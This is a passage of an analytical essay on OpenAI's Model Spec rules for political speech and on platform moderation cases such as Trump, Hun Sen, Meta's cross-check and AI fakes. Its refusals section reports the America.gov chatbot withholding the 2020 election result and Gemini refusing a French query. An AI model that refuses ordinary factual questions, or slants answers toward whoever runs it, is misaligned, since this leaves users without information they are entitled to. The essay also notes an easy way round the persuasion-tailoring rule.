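OpenAI limits tailored political persuasion even when users ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but not a case tailored to him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. But this means sincere users get a less useful answer.

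The rule is also fairly easy to get around. A campaigner can ask for a speech addressed to everybody and then send it only to frightened pensioners, though the rule does at least keep the assistant from helping to tailor the speech to them. OpenAI justifies its caution by citing its models' growing ability to persuade. The rule shouldn't prevent targeted corrections of fact. A message telling members of the religious minority that voting has not moved is aimed at a specific group, but it isn't designed to manipulate their political views.

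### Officials as targets

The citizen who wants to reply to the minister can get help, because the rule against gratuitous abuse is only a user-level default. A user can ask for mockery of any individual, whether an official or a private person, as long as it breaks no other rule, such as the one on protected groups. The rule therefore doesn't reflect the view in *Castells* that people may criticise a government more harshly than a private citizen.

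Public status makes a difference in the rules on privacy. The assistant may give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, it gives a user the Toronto mayor's office telephone number but refuses to give the mayor's personal number.

### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI lists five values in the new edition: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms.

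An accurate translation of the minister's clip fits most of these values well. It helps the reader understand the election, and professional translators aim for accuracy. Harm minimisation and care are also reasons to give some weight to the minority the minister insulted, so the values alone don't determine how the assistant should present the translation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The chain of command is basically the same, as are the "red lines", OpenAI's most general commitments about which uses of its models it will not allow. The clauses on hate and translation therefore probably work much as they did. But OpenAI also adjusted some defaults, so the 2025 wording is good but not conclusive evidence of the current rules.

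Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The minister's clip, which combines an insult with a false date, is a difficult case.

Objectivity is still the default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) adds that users and developers must request a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model shouldn't infer one from their presumed preferences. The rules already implied this in 2025, since only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. The requirement matters more now because the new edition also tells the model how to use memories and past conversations. A reader whose past conversations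 or memories show support for the minister should still get the same answer about the voting date.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, but they don't give the rule itself. For example, someone who believed the clip might ask, "What do I need to bring to the polling station on Wednesday?" An assistant that simply listed the required documents would reinforce the mistake. The default of factual accuracy already suggests that it should correct the date before answering.

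OpenAI admitted in both editions that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz contrasted OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Guidance about character may adapt better to unforeseen cases, but specific rules make it easier for a voter or journalist to work out in advance what the assistant should do and to show afterwards that it did something else.

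### Five requests about the minister's clip

The 2025 edition leads to different results depending on what the user asks for:

| Request | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the pasted words | Transform text that the user supplies | A full translation, including the insult |
| Summarise them | The same | A summary that doesn't hide the insult |
| Check whether they are true | Answer factual questions from evidence | A plain correction of the voting date |
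| Write a similar speech | Don't generate hateful content | A refusal, with an offer of other help |
| Read them aloud in the minister's voice | Use only preset voices | A reading in a preset voice |

The permission's text covers translation, and the document's structure implies that it covers hate. It is less clear whether the assistant should add that the voting date has not changed. The clause limits the output to material from the user's input, but its purpose is to keep out new disallowed content, and a correct date isn't disallowed. The clause doesn't require a correction either, so the case for adding one rests on the general emphasis on accuracy.

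The assistant shouldn't lecture the reader on tolerance. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the assistant to mention heavy regulation but not to begin with ethical objections. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, so the reader shouldn't have to explain why they want the insult translated.

**Summary.** The same permission applies, but a summary leaves more to the assistant's judgement. "The minister made controversial remarks about religion" is polite but hides that the minister insulted a particular group. OpenAI's warning against selective omission implies that the summary should make this clear, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should quote the slur or describe it. If the reader instead wants a summary of everything the minister has said about the minority this year, the assistant has to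 find the statements itself and would then need the exception for critical and educational contexts.

**Fact-checking** the statement needs no special permission, because the assistant can correct the date without repeating the insult. The assistant should also check the insult against the evidence, but only if it contains a factual claim, for example that members of the minority commit most of the country's crimes.

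Deciding which sources are reliable is harder. A model that trusts government statements could take a minister's announcement as an official source on when people vote and repeat a false date. It would do better to check with the body that runs the election. If the minister controls that body, the published election law and independent reporting would be safer.

The ban on hateful content applies to anyone who asks for a similar speech, including the minister's own office. Adding a disclaimer doesn't make the content acceptable. OpenAI gives an example of an unacceptable answer in which the assistant says it doesn't endorse ISIS's views, then writes a recruitment pamphlet for the group.

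The false voting date falls under a different rule. One of OpenAI's red lines bars people from using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI doesn't mention voting dates there, but a speech that sends voters to the polls on the wrong day is a clear case.

The assistant can still write a persuasive speech for the minister about taxes, or respectfully discuss religion's role in public life. Fiction is harder to classify, because OpenAI tells the assistant to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view, but ranks that instruction below the ban on hate. A novelist who needs a convincingly bigoted minister would have to argue that the scene depicts hatred critically.

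**The minister's voice.** OpenAI's models may speak only in the preset voice the user or developer has selected, though they can vary its tone and pace. This is a system-level rule, so neither the reader nor a newspaper building a product on the model can change it. The rule has no exception for satire or consent, which implies that the assistant couldn't imitate the minister even if the minister's own office asked. The reader can still hear the whole translation, including the insult, in the preset voice.

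## Documented wrongful removals, exemptions and refusals

Companies don't always follow their published rules, and the rules often allow opposite decisions about the same post. Documented cases can show where the process goes wrong, but not how often. A case usually becomes known because somebody important complained, a reporter noticed it or an appeal body selected it, while correct decisions to leave a post up are rarely reported.

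The Oversight Board's cases are the most informative because Meta answers the Board's questions about what software did and what people did. In older cases, companies often said only that they had made a mistake.

### Removals of quoted and historical material

In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the photograph "Napalm Girl" on Facebook in a discussion of pictures that had changed the history of war. Facebook removed it for nudity and suspended Egeland. It then removed the picture from the page of *Aftenposten*, a newspaper that had reported on the dispute, and from the page of Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. After an international outcry, Facebook restored the photograph that September because of its historical importance. Meta says the picture is visible on its platforms today because of the newsworthiness allowance.

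Former employees told Reuters that Facebook had used this photograph in training as an example of what to remove. The mistake was therefore in the instructions, and a more accurate classifier trained on them would have removed the photograph more reliably. The photograph did show a naked child, so Facebook could have kept it up only by making an exception.

In the days before 4 July 2018, the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, was posting the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments. Facebook removed the one containing the phrase "merciless Indian Savages" as hate speech, then restored it and apologised. The paper's managing editor assumed that software had made the decision, but Facebook neither confirmed nor denied this in its apology. Anyone who had seen the earlier instalments would have understood that the newspaper was only reproducing the signers' insult,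 but a system that judged the post alone would have had much less context.

In June 2022, YouTube removed a video uploaded by the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The video was an excerpt from the committee's hearings and included a clip of Donald Trump falsely claiming that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. YouTube removed it under its ban on such claims, saying that it enforced the rule equally for everyone and that the video did not give enough context. It did not say whether software or a person had found the video.

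The committee was plainly showing the claim to refute it, so the removal kept evidence about an official from the public without protecting anyone from an attempt to mislead them. YouTube's complaint about context has some merit, because people can share a short excerpt without the rest of the hearing, but asking the committee to add a caption would have addressed that. YouTube dropped the underlying ban a year later.

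Politicians have also had posts removed when they quoted an opponent. In August 2019 Twitter locked the campaign account of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the US Senate, for posting a video of protesters outside his home, one of whom was shouting violent threats against him. Twitter first insisted that the video broke its rules, but allowed it behind a notice after Republican campaign organisations had said they would stop buying advertisements on Twitter.

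Earlier that year Facebook had removed advertisements by Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator running for president, that called for breaking up Facebook. The company said the ads misused its logo, but restored them after press coverage, in the interest of robust debate. The two cases show that a well-known politician can get a decision reversed within days, by means that ordinary users don't have, but they are too few to show whether platforms favour either party.

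### Trump's posts and suspension

During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, Trump posted "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" on both Twitter and Facebook. Twitter hid the post behind a public-interest notice for glorifying violence. Facebook left it up. Mark Zuckerberg said the company read the post as a warning that the state might use force, and its rules allowed such warnings. He added that Facebook would remove a post that incited violence even if it was newsworthy and came from a politician.

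Many critics saw this as special treatment for Trump. Facebook had not formally granted an exemption, because it had decided that the post broke no rule, but a generous reading of a rule can protect a politician just as well as an exemption. Facebook did remove a video that August in which Trump said that children were almost immune to Covid-19.

On 6 January 2021, during the attack on the Capitol, Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home but also said they were loved and "very special". He praised them again in a written post later that day. Facebook removed both posts under its rule against praising people engaged in violence, and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it made the suspension indefinite.

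In May 2021 the Oversight Board agreed that Trump's posts broke Facebook's rules and that the danger justified a suspension. But it objected that the rules didn't provide for a suspension with no end date or conditions for return. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty based on clear rules. The company chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

Facebook also told the Board that reviewers or software had initially marked 20 other pieces of Trump's content as violations, but that the company ultimately decided none of them were. The extra review may have corrected mistakes, or it may have found innocent readings for posts that would have been removed if someone else had written them. Outsiders couldn't tell which without seeing the posts and comparing them with similar ones by ordinary users.

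### Hun Sen's threats

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, livestreamed a speech in which he threatened opponents who had accused his party of stealing votes in local elections. He told them to choose between the legal system and "a bat", said he would gather party supporters to beat them up, and talked of sending gangsters to their homes. His Facebook page had about 14 million followers, and the recording was viewed about 600,000 times.

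The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) describes how Meta handled the video. Three users reported it, five times in all. Meta's automated systems didn't prioritise the reports and closed them without human review. When the users appealed, two reviewers found no violation. Meta's specialists, who had received the video separately, decided on 18 January that it broke the rule against violent threats, but granted it a newsworthiness allowance.

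Meta argued that Cambodians needed to hear warnings that their government might use violence, especially because Meta believed local media hadn't reported the threats. It also pointed out that most of the speech was about politics and government, the threats lasted only a few minutes, and they weren't connected to an armed conflict.

The Oversight Board overturned the decision in June. It acknowledged a strong argument for letting Cambodians see their leader threaten people, but thought most of them already knew he did. Its best objection was to Meta counting the lack of a free press as a reason to keep Hun Sen's post. His government had shut down almost all independent media, so Meta's reasoning would let a leader gain latitude by closing newspapers.

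The Board went further and said that direct incitement by a public figure should never qualify for the allowance, because journalists would report anything the public needed to know. This is hard to reconcile with its own evidence about Cambodia. It cited a UN expert who found "virtually no free media outlets" there, and Voice of Democracy, an outlet that reported the threats, had been closed by February.

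A better reason for the same conclusion is that a threat does harm by reaching the people it threatens. The same words warn and intimidate an opposition activist who watches the video, so a notice can't preserve the warning and remove the intimidation. A news report condemning the threats can at least tell people about them without serving as the prime minister's own announcement, and the Board would allow such reports. The Board also suggested that Meta consider preserving removed posts for researchers and journalists.

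Meta removed the video of Hun Sen's speech, as the Oversight Board's binding decision required, but rejected the Board's nonbinding recommendation to suspend him for at least six months. Meta explained in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) that its protocol for public figures during civil unrest was meant for crises of limited duration. Cambodia's repression had no obvious end, so a suspension might also have been indefinite. Meta had written the protocol to address the Board's objection to Trump's indefinite suspension.

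This is a fair concern about renewing a suspension repeatedly, but a poor reason to reject a first one of six months. Meta also said that Cambodia didn't meet its threshold for a crisis, which depended partly on whether human rights had deteriorated significantly from the country's baseline. A country whose government has been repressive for decades may never meet that test because its baseline is already so low. The Board stood by its decision, according to Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia’s former Prime Minister*.

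The case also showed that a second check on proposed removals does little about a threat that nobody proposed to remove. Meta said that it had enrolled the vast majority of heads of state and senior government members in its extra-review programme, but acknowledged that the programme was mainly intended to prevent wrongful removals. It said it was considering whether to give its classifiers a signal that a post came from a head of state, so that people would review it sooner.

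Extra review doesn't always prevent wrongful removals. In 2024 Meta removed posts by Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, about the killing of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh. Anwar had offered his condolences, and Meta bans praise and support for Hamas. After the Malaysian government demanded an explanation, Meta apologised for an "operational error" and restored the posts with a newsworthiness label. If Anwar was enrolled in the extra-review programme, it failed to protect the kind of post it was designed for.

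### The torn Russian passport

Meta's process came much closer to working as intended in a case that began in August 2025. A Russian activist, whom Russia had convicted of treason and later released in a prisoner swap, tore up his passport at a press event in Germany. A German news agency posted a photograph on Facebook that showed the page with his personal details. Meta's privacy rule prohibits posting such details, even when people post their own.

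The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026) describes how Meta handled the post. Within hours, it was flagged by a classifier that looks for harmful content likely to spread widely, but Meta didn't prioritise that flag for review. Two hours later, a second classifier, trained to catch the most viral potential violations, put it in a queue. Several reviewers found that it broke the privacy rule. Meta then gave the post extra review because the agency was a high-profile user, and specialists kept it up under the newsworthiness allowance.

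Neither classifier was designed to detect passports. Meta told the Board that it had no dedicated classifier for personal information and no automated way to tell whether people were posting their own details or somebody else's. It thought that software could learn to detect the information but that determining the context would be much harder. It also feared that malicious users would claim to be protesting.

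The agency's status probably mattered, because a small blog might not have had the second round of review that led to the allowance. The blog's copy might not have been removed automatically, though, since Meta generally removes personal information only after human review.

A majority of the Oversight Board agreed with Meta because the activist had invited the press to watch, which suggested that he wanted publicity and accepted the risks, and because the Russian authorities already knew his details. The minority replied that criminals and other private actors didn't know his details, and that he had first tried to burn the passport, which would have destroyed them, and tore it only when that failed. They argued that agreeing to be photographed didn't mean agreeing to have his details online indefinitely.

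The minority also argued, persuasively, that the agency could have reported the protest without revealing the details. The public interest was in the protest, and the passport number added almost nothing to it. Meta noted that its editing tools let users cover such information before posting. The allowance kept the whole photograph up. Reposting it with the number covered would have preserved nearly all its public value, but requesting that would have delayed the news, and the majority thought the activist should be free to choose the risk.

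The Oversight Board called on Meta to explain how it weighs factors such as a country's circumstances, its political structure and the nature of the speech when applying the newsworthiness allowance, though it did not object to the allowance's flexibility as such. Hun Sen's case had already shown that the same factor can be read in opposite ways, since Meta and the Board disagreed over what Cambodia's lack of a free press implied.

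### Fabricated videos of politicians

Public-figure status can also leave politicians less protected from other people's posts. In November 2025, a Facebook page posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader. The video shows him complaining with exaggerated frustration about automated campaign calls. It had more than 100,000 views.

According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), 209 users reported the video within three weeks. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision found no violation. Independent fact-checkers didn't rate the video. One of the users appealed to the Board, which announced the case in April 2026, less than two weeks after Magyar's party won the election.

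The user who had posted the video deleted it, and the Board announced on 12 May that it could no longer review the case. A user who expects to lose can apparently avoid a ruling in a case like this by deleting the post.

In Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), the company said the video neither risked imminent physical harm nor interfered with political processes. It also thought an AI label was unnecessary because the video seemed intended to be funny. More than 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, which gives some support to that reading, though people also laugh at videos of politicians that they believe are real. Meta told the Oversight Board that the video had appeared well before the election. That reasoning makes sense for a post giving a false voting date, but a false impression of a candidate can last for months.

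In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on a realistic fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women" (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, and no person reviewed it after they appealed either.

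After the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rule. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company removes unwanted manipulated images of private adults but doesn't give adult public figures the same protection. Meta interpreted the statement about rape as referring to some refugees, not all or most. It also said, as it had about Magyar's video, that the clip seemed intended for comedic effect.

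The Oversight Board ordered the video's removal because a majority thought it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal. The majority wouldn't have removed the video as misinformation, but wanted a "High Risk" AI label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

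The decisive reason for removing the video was the harm to refugees, and the councillor's own interests counted for little. The Board agreed that, as a public figure, she had less protection from bullying. If the fake had made her say something foolish about taxes, it would probably have stayed up with a label under the majority's reasoning. The freedom to criticise officials is a good reason to allow open mockery, but a convincing fake gives voters false evidence about what an official believes, and a local councillor has fewer ways to correct it than a prime minister.

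### Refusals by assistants

Fewer refusals by assistants have been documented, partly because no equivalent of the Oversight Board investigates them. The best-reported recent example involves questions about an official's claims rather than requests to translate or quote them.

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. According to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, when Associated Press journalists tested the chatbot, it answered that federal sources didn't show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including whether he had been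 impeached or convicted of felonies.

The refusals weren't consistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes tests that several Axios journalists ran the next day. At about 9:15 that morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won. It also refused to tell an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. It also continued to reject some of Trump's other claims. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that on the same day it denied that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

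The headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House for the refusals, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The question might be on the edge of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers could be a matter of chance. The site also uses two different models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI evaluation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the site's restrictions might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted.

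Whatever the cause, a ban on political commentary is a bad reason to withhold an election result. The chatbot told Lotz that it answered questions about "official information", and the result of a presidential election is official information. Withholding the result helps the politician who disputes it. The conflict of interest is greater than on a commercial platform because that politician leads the government that runs the chatbot.

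In another test, by the art news site Urgent Matter, the chatbot declined to say whether Trump had ever been sued over art and called him "a private individual" (Schrader, 2026, *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words*). That is an odd description of a sitting president, though this was one outlet's experience.

One user, Isackson (2026), wrote in *Whose Safety?* that Gemini refused a question in French about a Russian journalist's comments on unrest in Paris after a football match, but answered a similar question in English. Gemini's explanation was that its safety filters caused the refusal. That is possible, since a filter can work differently in different languages, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of the cause. The two questions also weren't identical, so the wording may have mattered more than the language. A proper test would ask exactly the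 same question many times in each language.

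## Figures from platforms in operation

Meta grants very few newsworthiness allowances. Meta has published four yearly counts, each running from June to June. The shares are calculated from its numbers:

| Year | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | Not published |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
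| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

Politicians' share jumped in 2023–24 mostly because everyone else received 42 fewer allowances than the year before, while politicians received five more. The jump is therefore weak evidence of growing favouritism. Meta gives no reason for the fall. The number for politicians rose again in 2024–25, to the highest of the four years. Meta published each count in August, but by 23 September 2026 it had not added one for 2025–26.

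Outsiders can't calculate an approval rate, because Meta doesn't publish how many posts its staff considered and turned down. Twenty allowances for politicians would suggest leniency if staff had considered 25 posts, but strictness if they had considered 2,000. The counts also leave out posts that software deleted before anyone considered an exception. The looser rules Meta announced in January 2025 may also have lowered the last count, which ended about five months later.

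The numbers also don't measure whether Meta's decisions were right. They include wrongful exemptions as well as justified ones, and they omit wrongful refusals. For example, Meta granted the allowance for Hun Sen's threats in January 2023. The Oversight Board later overturned that decision, but it is presumably one of the nine allowances counted for politicians in 2022–23.

### Who got extra review

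Anyone's post is eligible for an allowance, but very few posts reach staff who can grant one. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, reports that about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified as breaking a rule reached those staff through cross-check, Meta's system of extra review. Posts by users on the cross-check lists were guaranteed to reach them before Meta acted. A listed politician therefore had a far better chance of an allowance than an unlisted citizen, even though the test was the same for both.

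Meta started its cross-check system in 2013, and until September 2020 most employees could add users to its lists. According to Meta, the lists included about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, in October 2021. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* gives a larger figure of millions of accounts, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed, which may describe an earlier period. The documents also included a confidential internal review from 2019, which said of listed users that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences" (quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*).

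By 2022 Meta's lists covered officials, people caught up in major events, media organisations, businesses and celebrities. They also covered users whom Meta had often penalised by mistake and users whose posts carried a legal risk. A dedicated team made sure that every eligible official was enrolled. Officials' places did not expire automatically, while most others lapsed after a year. Meta had no comparable way of finding journalists and human rights defenders, so their enrolment depended on local staff knowing about them.

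Meta also considered how senior the executive dealing with a mistake would have to be, which favoured people who could reach an executive. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the content that got this review.

### How cross-check delayed removals

A listed user's post could go through five stages:

1. Software or a reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule. Meta leaves it up.
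2. A regional team that knows the country and its language checks the post.
3. If the regional team confirms the violation, the Early Response Team checks it again. This team can grant a newsworthiness allowance and is the first that can order removal, but it relies on the regional team for translations and local context.
4. In difficult cases, specialists and local legal, communications and public policy staff join the review.
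5. Occasionally, the company's senior leaders decide.

The process stopped and the post stayed up as soon as any reviewer found no violation. This made wrongful removals unlikely, but one mistaken reviewer was enough to keep a violation online. As a hypothetical example, if the regional team and the Early Response Team each mistakenly cleared 10% of the real violations they reviewed, 19% would stay up.

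Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. If officials' posts get their engagement as early as the news posts Goldstein and colleagues studied, the typical decision came after nearly everyone who would see the post had already seen it.

Meta said that the posts with the longest waits were mostly minor violations. The best-known exception is a video posted by the Brazilian footballer Neymar that showed intimate images of another person without consent. It stayed up for more than a day and got 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also told the Oversight Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty would have been to disable the account.

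Meta judged cross-check by its "overturn rate", the percentage of checked posts that reviewers found to break no rule. For listed users, this ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods, so cross-check sometimes mostly prevented wrongful removals and sometimes mostly kept violating posts up during review. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a team that cleared every post would score 100%. The Board found no evidence that Meta tracked whether the final decisions were correct.

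Since early 2022, Meta has had a ranking system that can select any user's post for extra review, and reviewers overturned 70–80% of the decisions they checked this way. But they had to review listed users' posts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it. Judging by the overturn rate, many of those posts probably didn't break the rules.

The Board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. It still recommended extra review for public officials and candidates, along with journalists and human rights defenders, because what they say is likely to matter to the public. But it wanted Meta to review their posts separately from those of business partners, and to remove or hide the most serious violations during the review.

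### Meta's changes to cross-check

Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and agreed to study one. It promised to clear the backlog for listed users and, where possible, to use reviewers who speak the language of the post. It said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra review was finished. Meta has published little that shows how well it kept its commitments.

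Two of the refusals matter most for officials. Meta refused to publicly mark the accounts of listed politicians, arguing that a mark would attract attackers and encourage people to exploit the system. This argument has some merit, although a reader can guess that a head of government is on the list. Meta also refused to publish how many views violating posts received while they waited for review. Security is a much weaker reason for withholding this total, which would show how much harm the delays do better than any other figure.

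Only a designated group of employees can now add users to the lists. Users can ask to be left off, but Meta won't tell them whether they were ever listed. Meta says the ranking system accounts for most cross-check reviews.

Meta also has a separate process in which several reviewers look at the same post and the majority decides. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) describes greater use of this process as part of Meta's response to the Board. A majority vote does not inherently favor keeping posts up, so it suits a post that might cause serious harm better than a chain in which any one reviewer can clear it.

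### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several reviews before removal. By August it put the reduction at more than 75%.

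Meta did not publish the numbers behind these percentages, and fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better judgement. A platform that removed 75% fewer posts at the same error rate would also make 75% fewer mistakes. Meta acted on less content in many policy areas in early 2025, which probably explains some of the reduction in mistakes.

A better measure is precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, which Meta first published in December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check a sample of the content Meta acted on and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement.

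Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta summarized this as about one wrongful removal in ten, which is still within the range it had admitted to for December 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Instagram has improved, but the worldwide figures show no change comparable to the 75% fall in mistakes in the United States. Both claims can be true because the US figure counts mistakes in one country rather than the share of removals that were correct worldwide. Precision is the better measure of how far to trust a removal.

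Meta stresses that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but the absolute numbers are large. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reported more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its rate of mistakes stayed steady in the fourth quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of mistakes.

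Precision is a seriously incomplete measure for public-interest exceptions because the people who label the sample decide only whether a post broke a rule. If Meta removes a post that broke a rule but deserved an allowance, the removal counts as correct. In the earlier arithmetic, precision reflects F, the harm of removing innocent posts, but not V, the public value lost when violating posts are removed. Meta also gives no separate figure for politicians, whose posts are far too few to affect the average.

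### What happened to missed violations

Meta measures missed violations by prevalence, the percentage of all views that go to violating content. In the first quarter of 2025, as the number of mistakes fell, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. But bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Violent content rose again in the second quarter, and Meta attributed that increase to those efforts alone, so in this category, at least, reducing wrongful removals led to more missed violations.

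By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, about three times the level at the end of 2024. Meta's changes don't explain all of that increase. The company attributed the latest rise to world events, and in 2025 it had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples, which raised the measured figures.

Prevalence is even harder to interpret for hate speech, because Meta measures it against the rules in force at the time. When the company began allowing some statements about immigration and gender in January 2025, those statements stopped counting as violations. Prevalence could stay flat while users saw more content that Meta used to remove, including content from politicians.

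### AI enforcement since March 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies such as Accenture for content moderation and more on AI systems built on large language models (Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026)). RTÉ reported that the company would introduce the new systems over the next few years.

According to early results published by Meta, its new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation in tests as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating high-profile people fell by 80%. This matters for officials because an exception is much less useful if the platform can't tell a real minister from a fake one. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98%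 of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. This could help when a minister speaks a less common language.

None of these results concerns political speech, and recognising a fake login page is a different skill from deciding whether voters need to see an insult. The first figures from normal operation do not cover political speech either. Nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credited to language models. Overall precision held up, so the models do not seem to have caught more by removing posts carelessly.

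Meta already uses language models to remove posts from review queues when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but a confident mistake could leave a politician's threat online without any reviewer seeing it, much as Meta's older systems closed the users' reports about Hun Sen. The mistake would not affect precision, because Meta calculates precision only from content it acted on. It might show up in prevalence, but Meta is starting to use AI to measure that too. If the models that look for violations and the models that measure them misread the same kinds of statement, both figures will look better than they should.

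### Labels and blocks on Trump's tweets

Independent researchers can't see a company's moderation queues, but they can follow public posts. *Twitter Flagged Donald Trump's Tweets with Election Misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,149 tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021. Twitter put warning labels on 303, blocked users from engaging with 16, and left the other 830 alone.

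The labelled tweets spread further and for longer on Twitter than those that were neither labelled nor blocked. Blocking limited the spread on Twitter, but the blocked messages appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than the other messages and got more attention there. This supports the argument that officials have other channels.

Twitter labelled tweets that made disputed claims about the election, and those were likely to spread widely anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that labels attract readers. Nobody knows how far the tweets would have spread without labels. The 16 blocked tweets were probably among the most inflammatory, and journalists and supporters had their own reasons to repeat them elsewhere. The comparison does show that a politician's tweet can still reach a very large audience when it carries only a label. X's current notice also limits likes and reposts,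 so it falls between the two measures in the study, labelling and blocking.

### Low-quality news and unequal penalties

*Social Media Sharing of Low-Quality News Sources by Political Elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) examines the links that members of the US Congress and the British and German parliaments tweeted between 2016 and 2022. It judges the websites mainly by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability. Republicans in Congress linked to untrustworthy sites increasingly often, and the gap between them and Democrats widened faster after Joe Biden's election. The differences between left and right were smaller and steadier in Britain and Germany.

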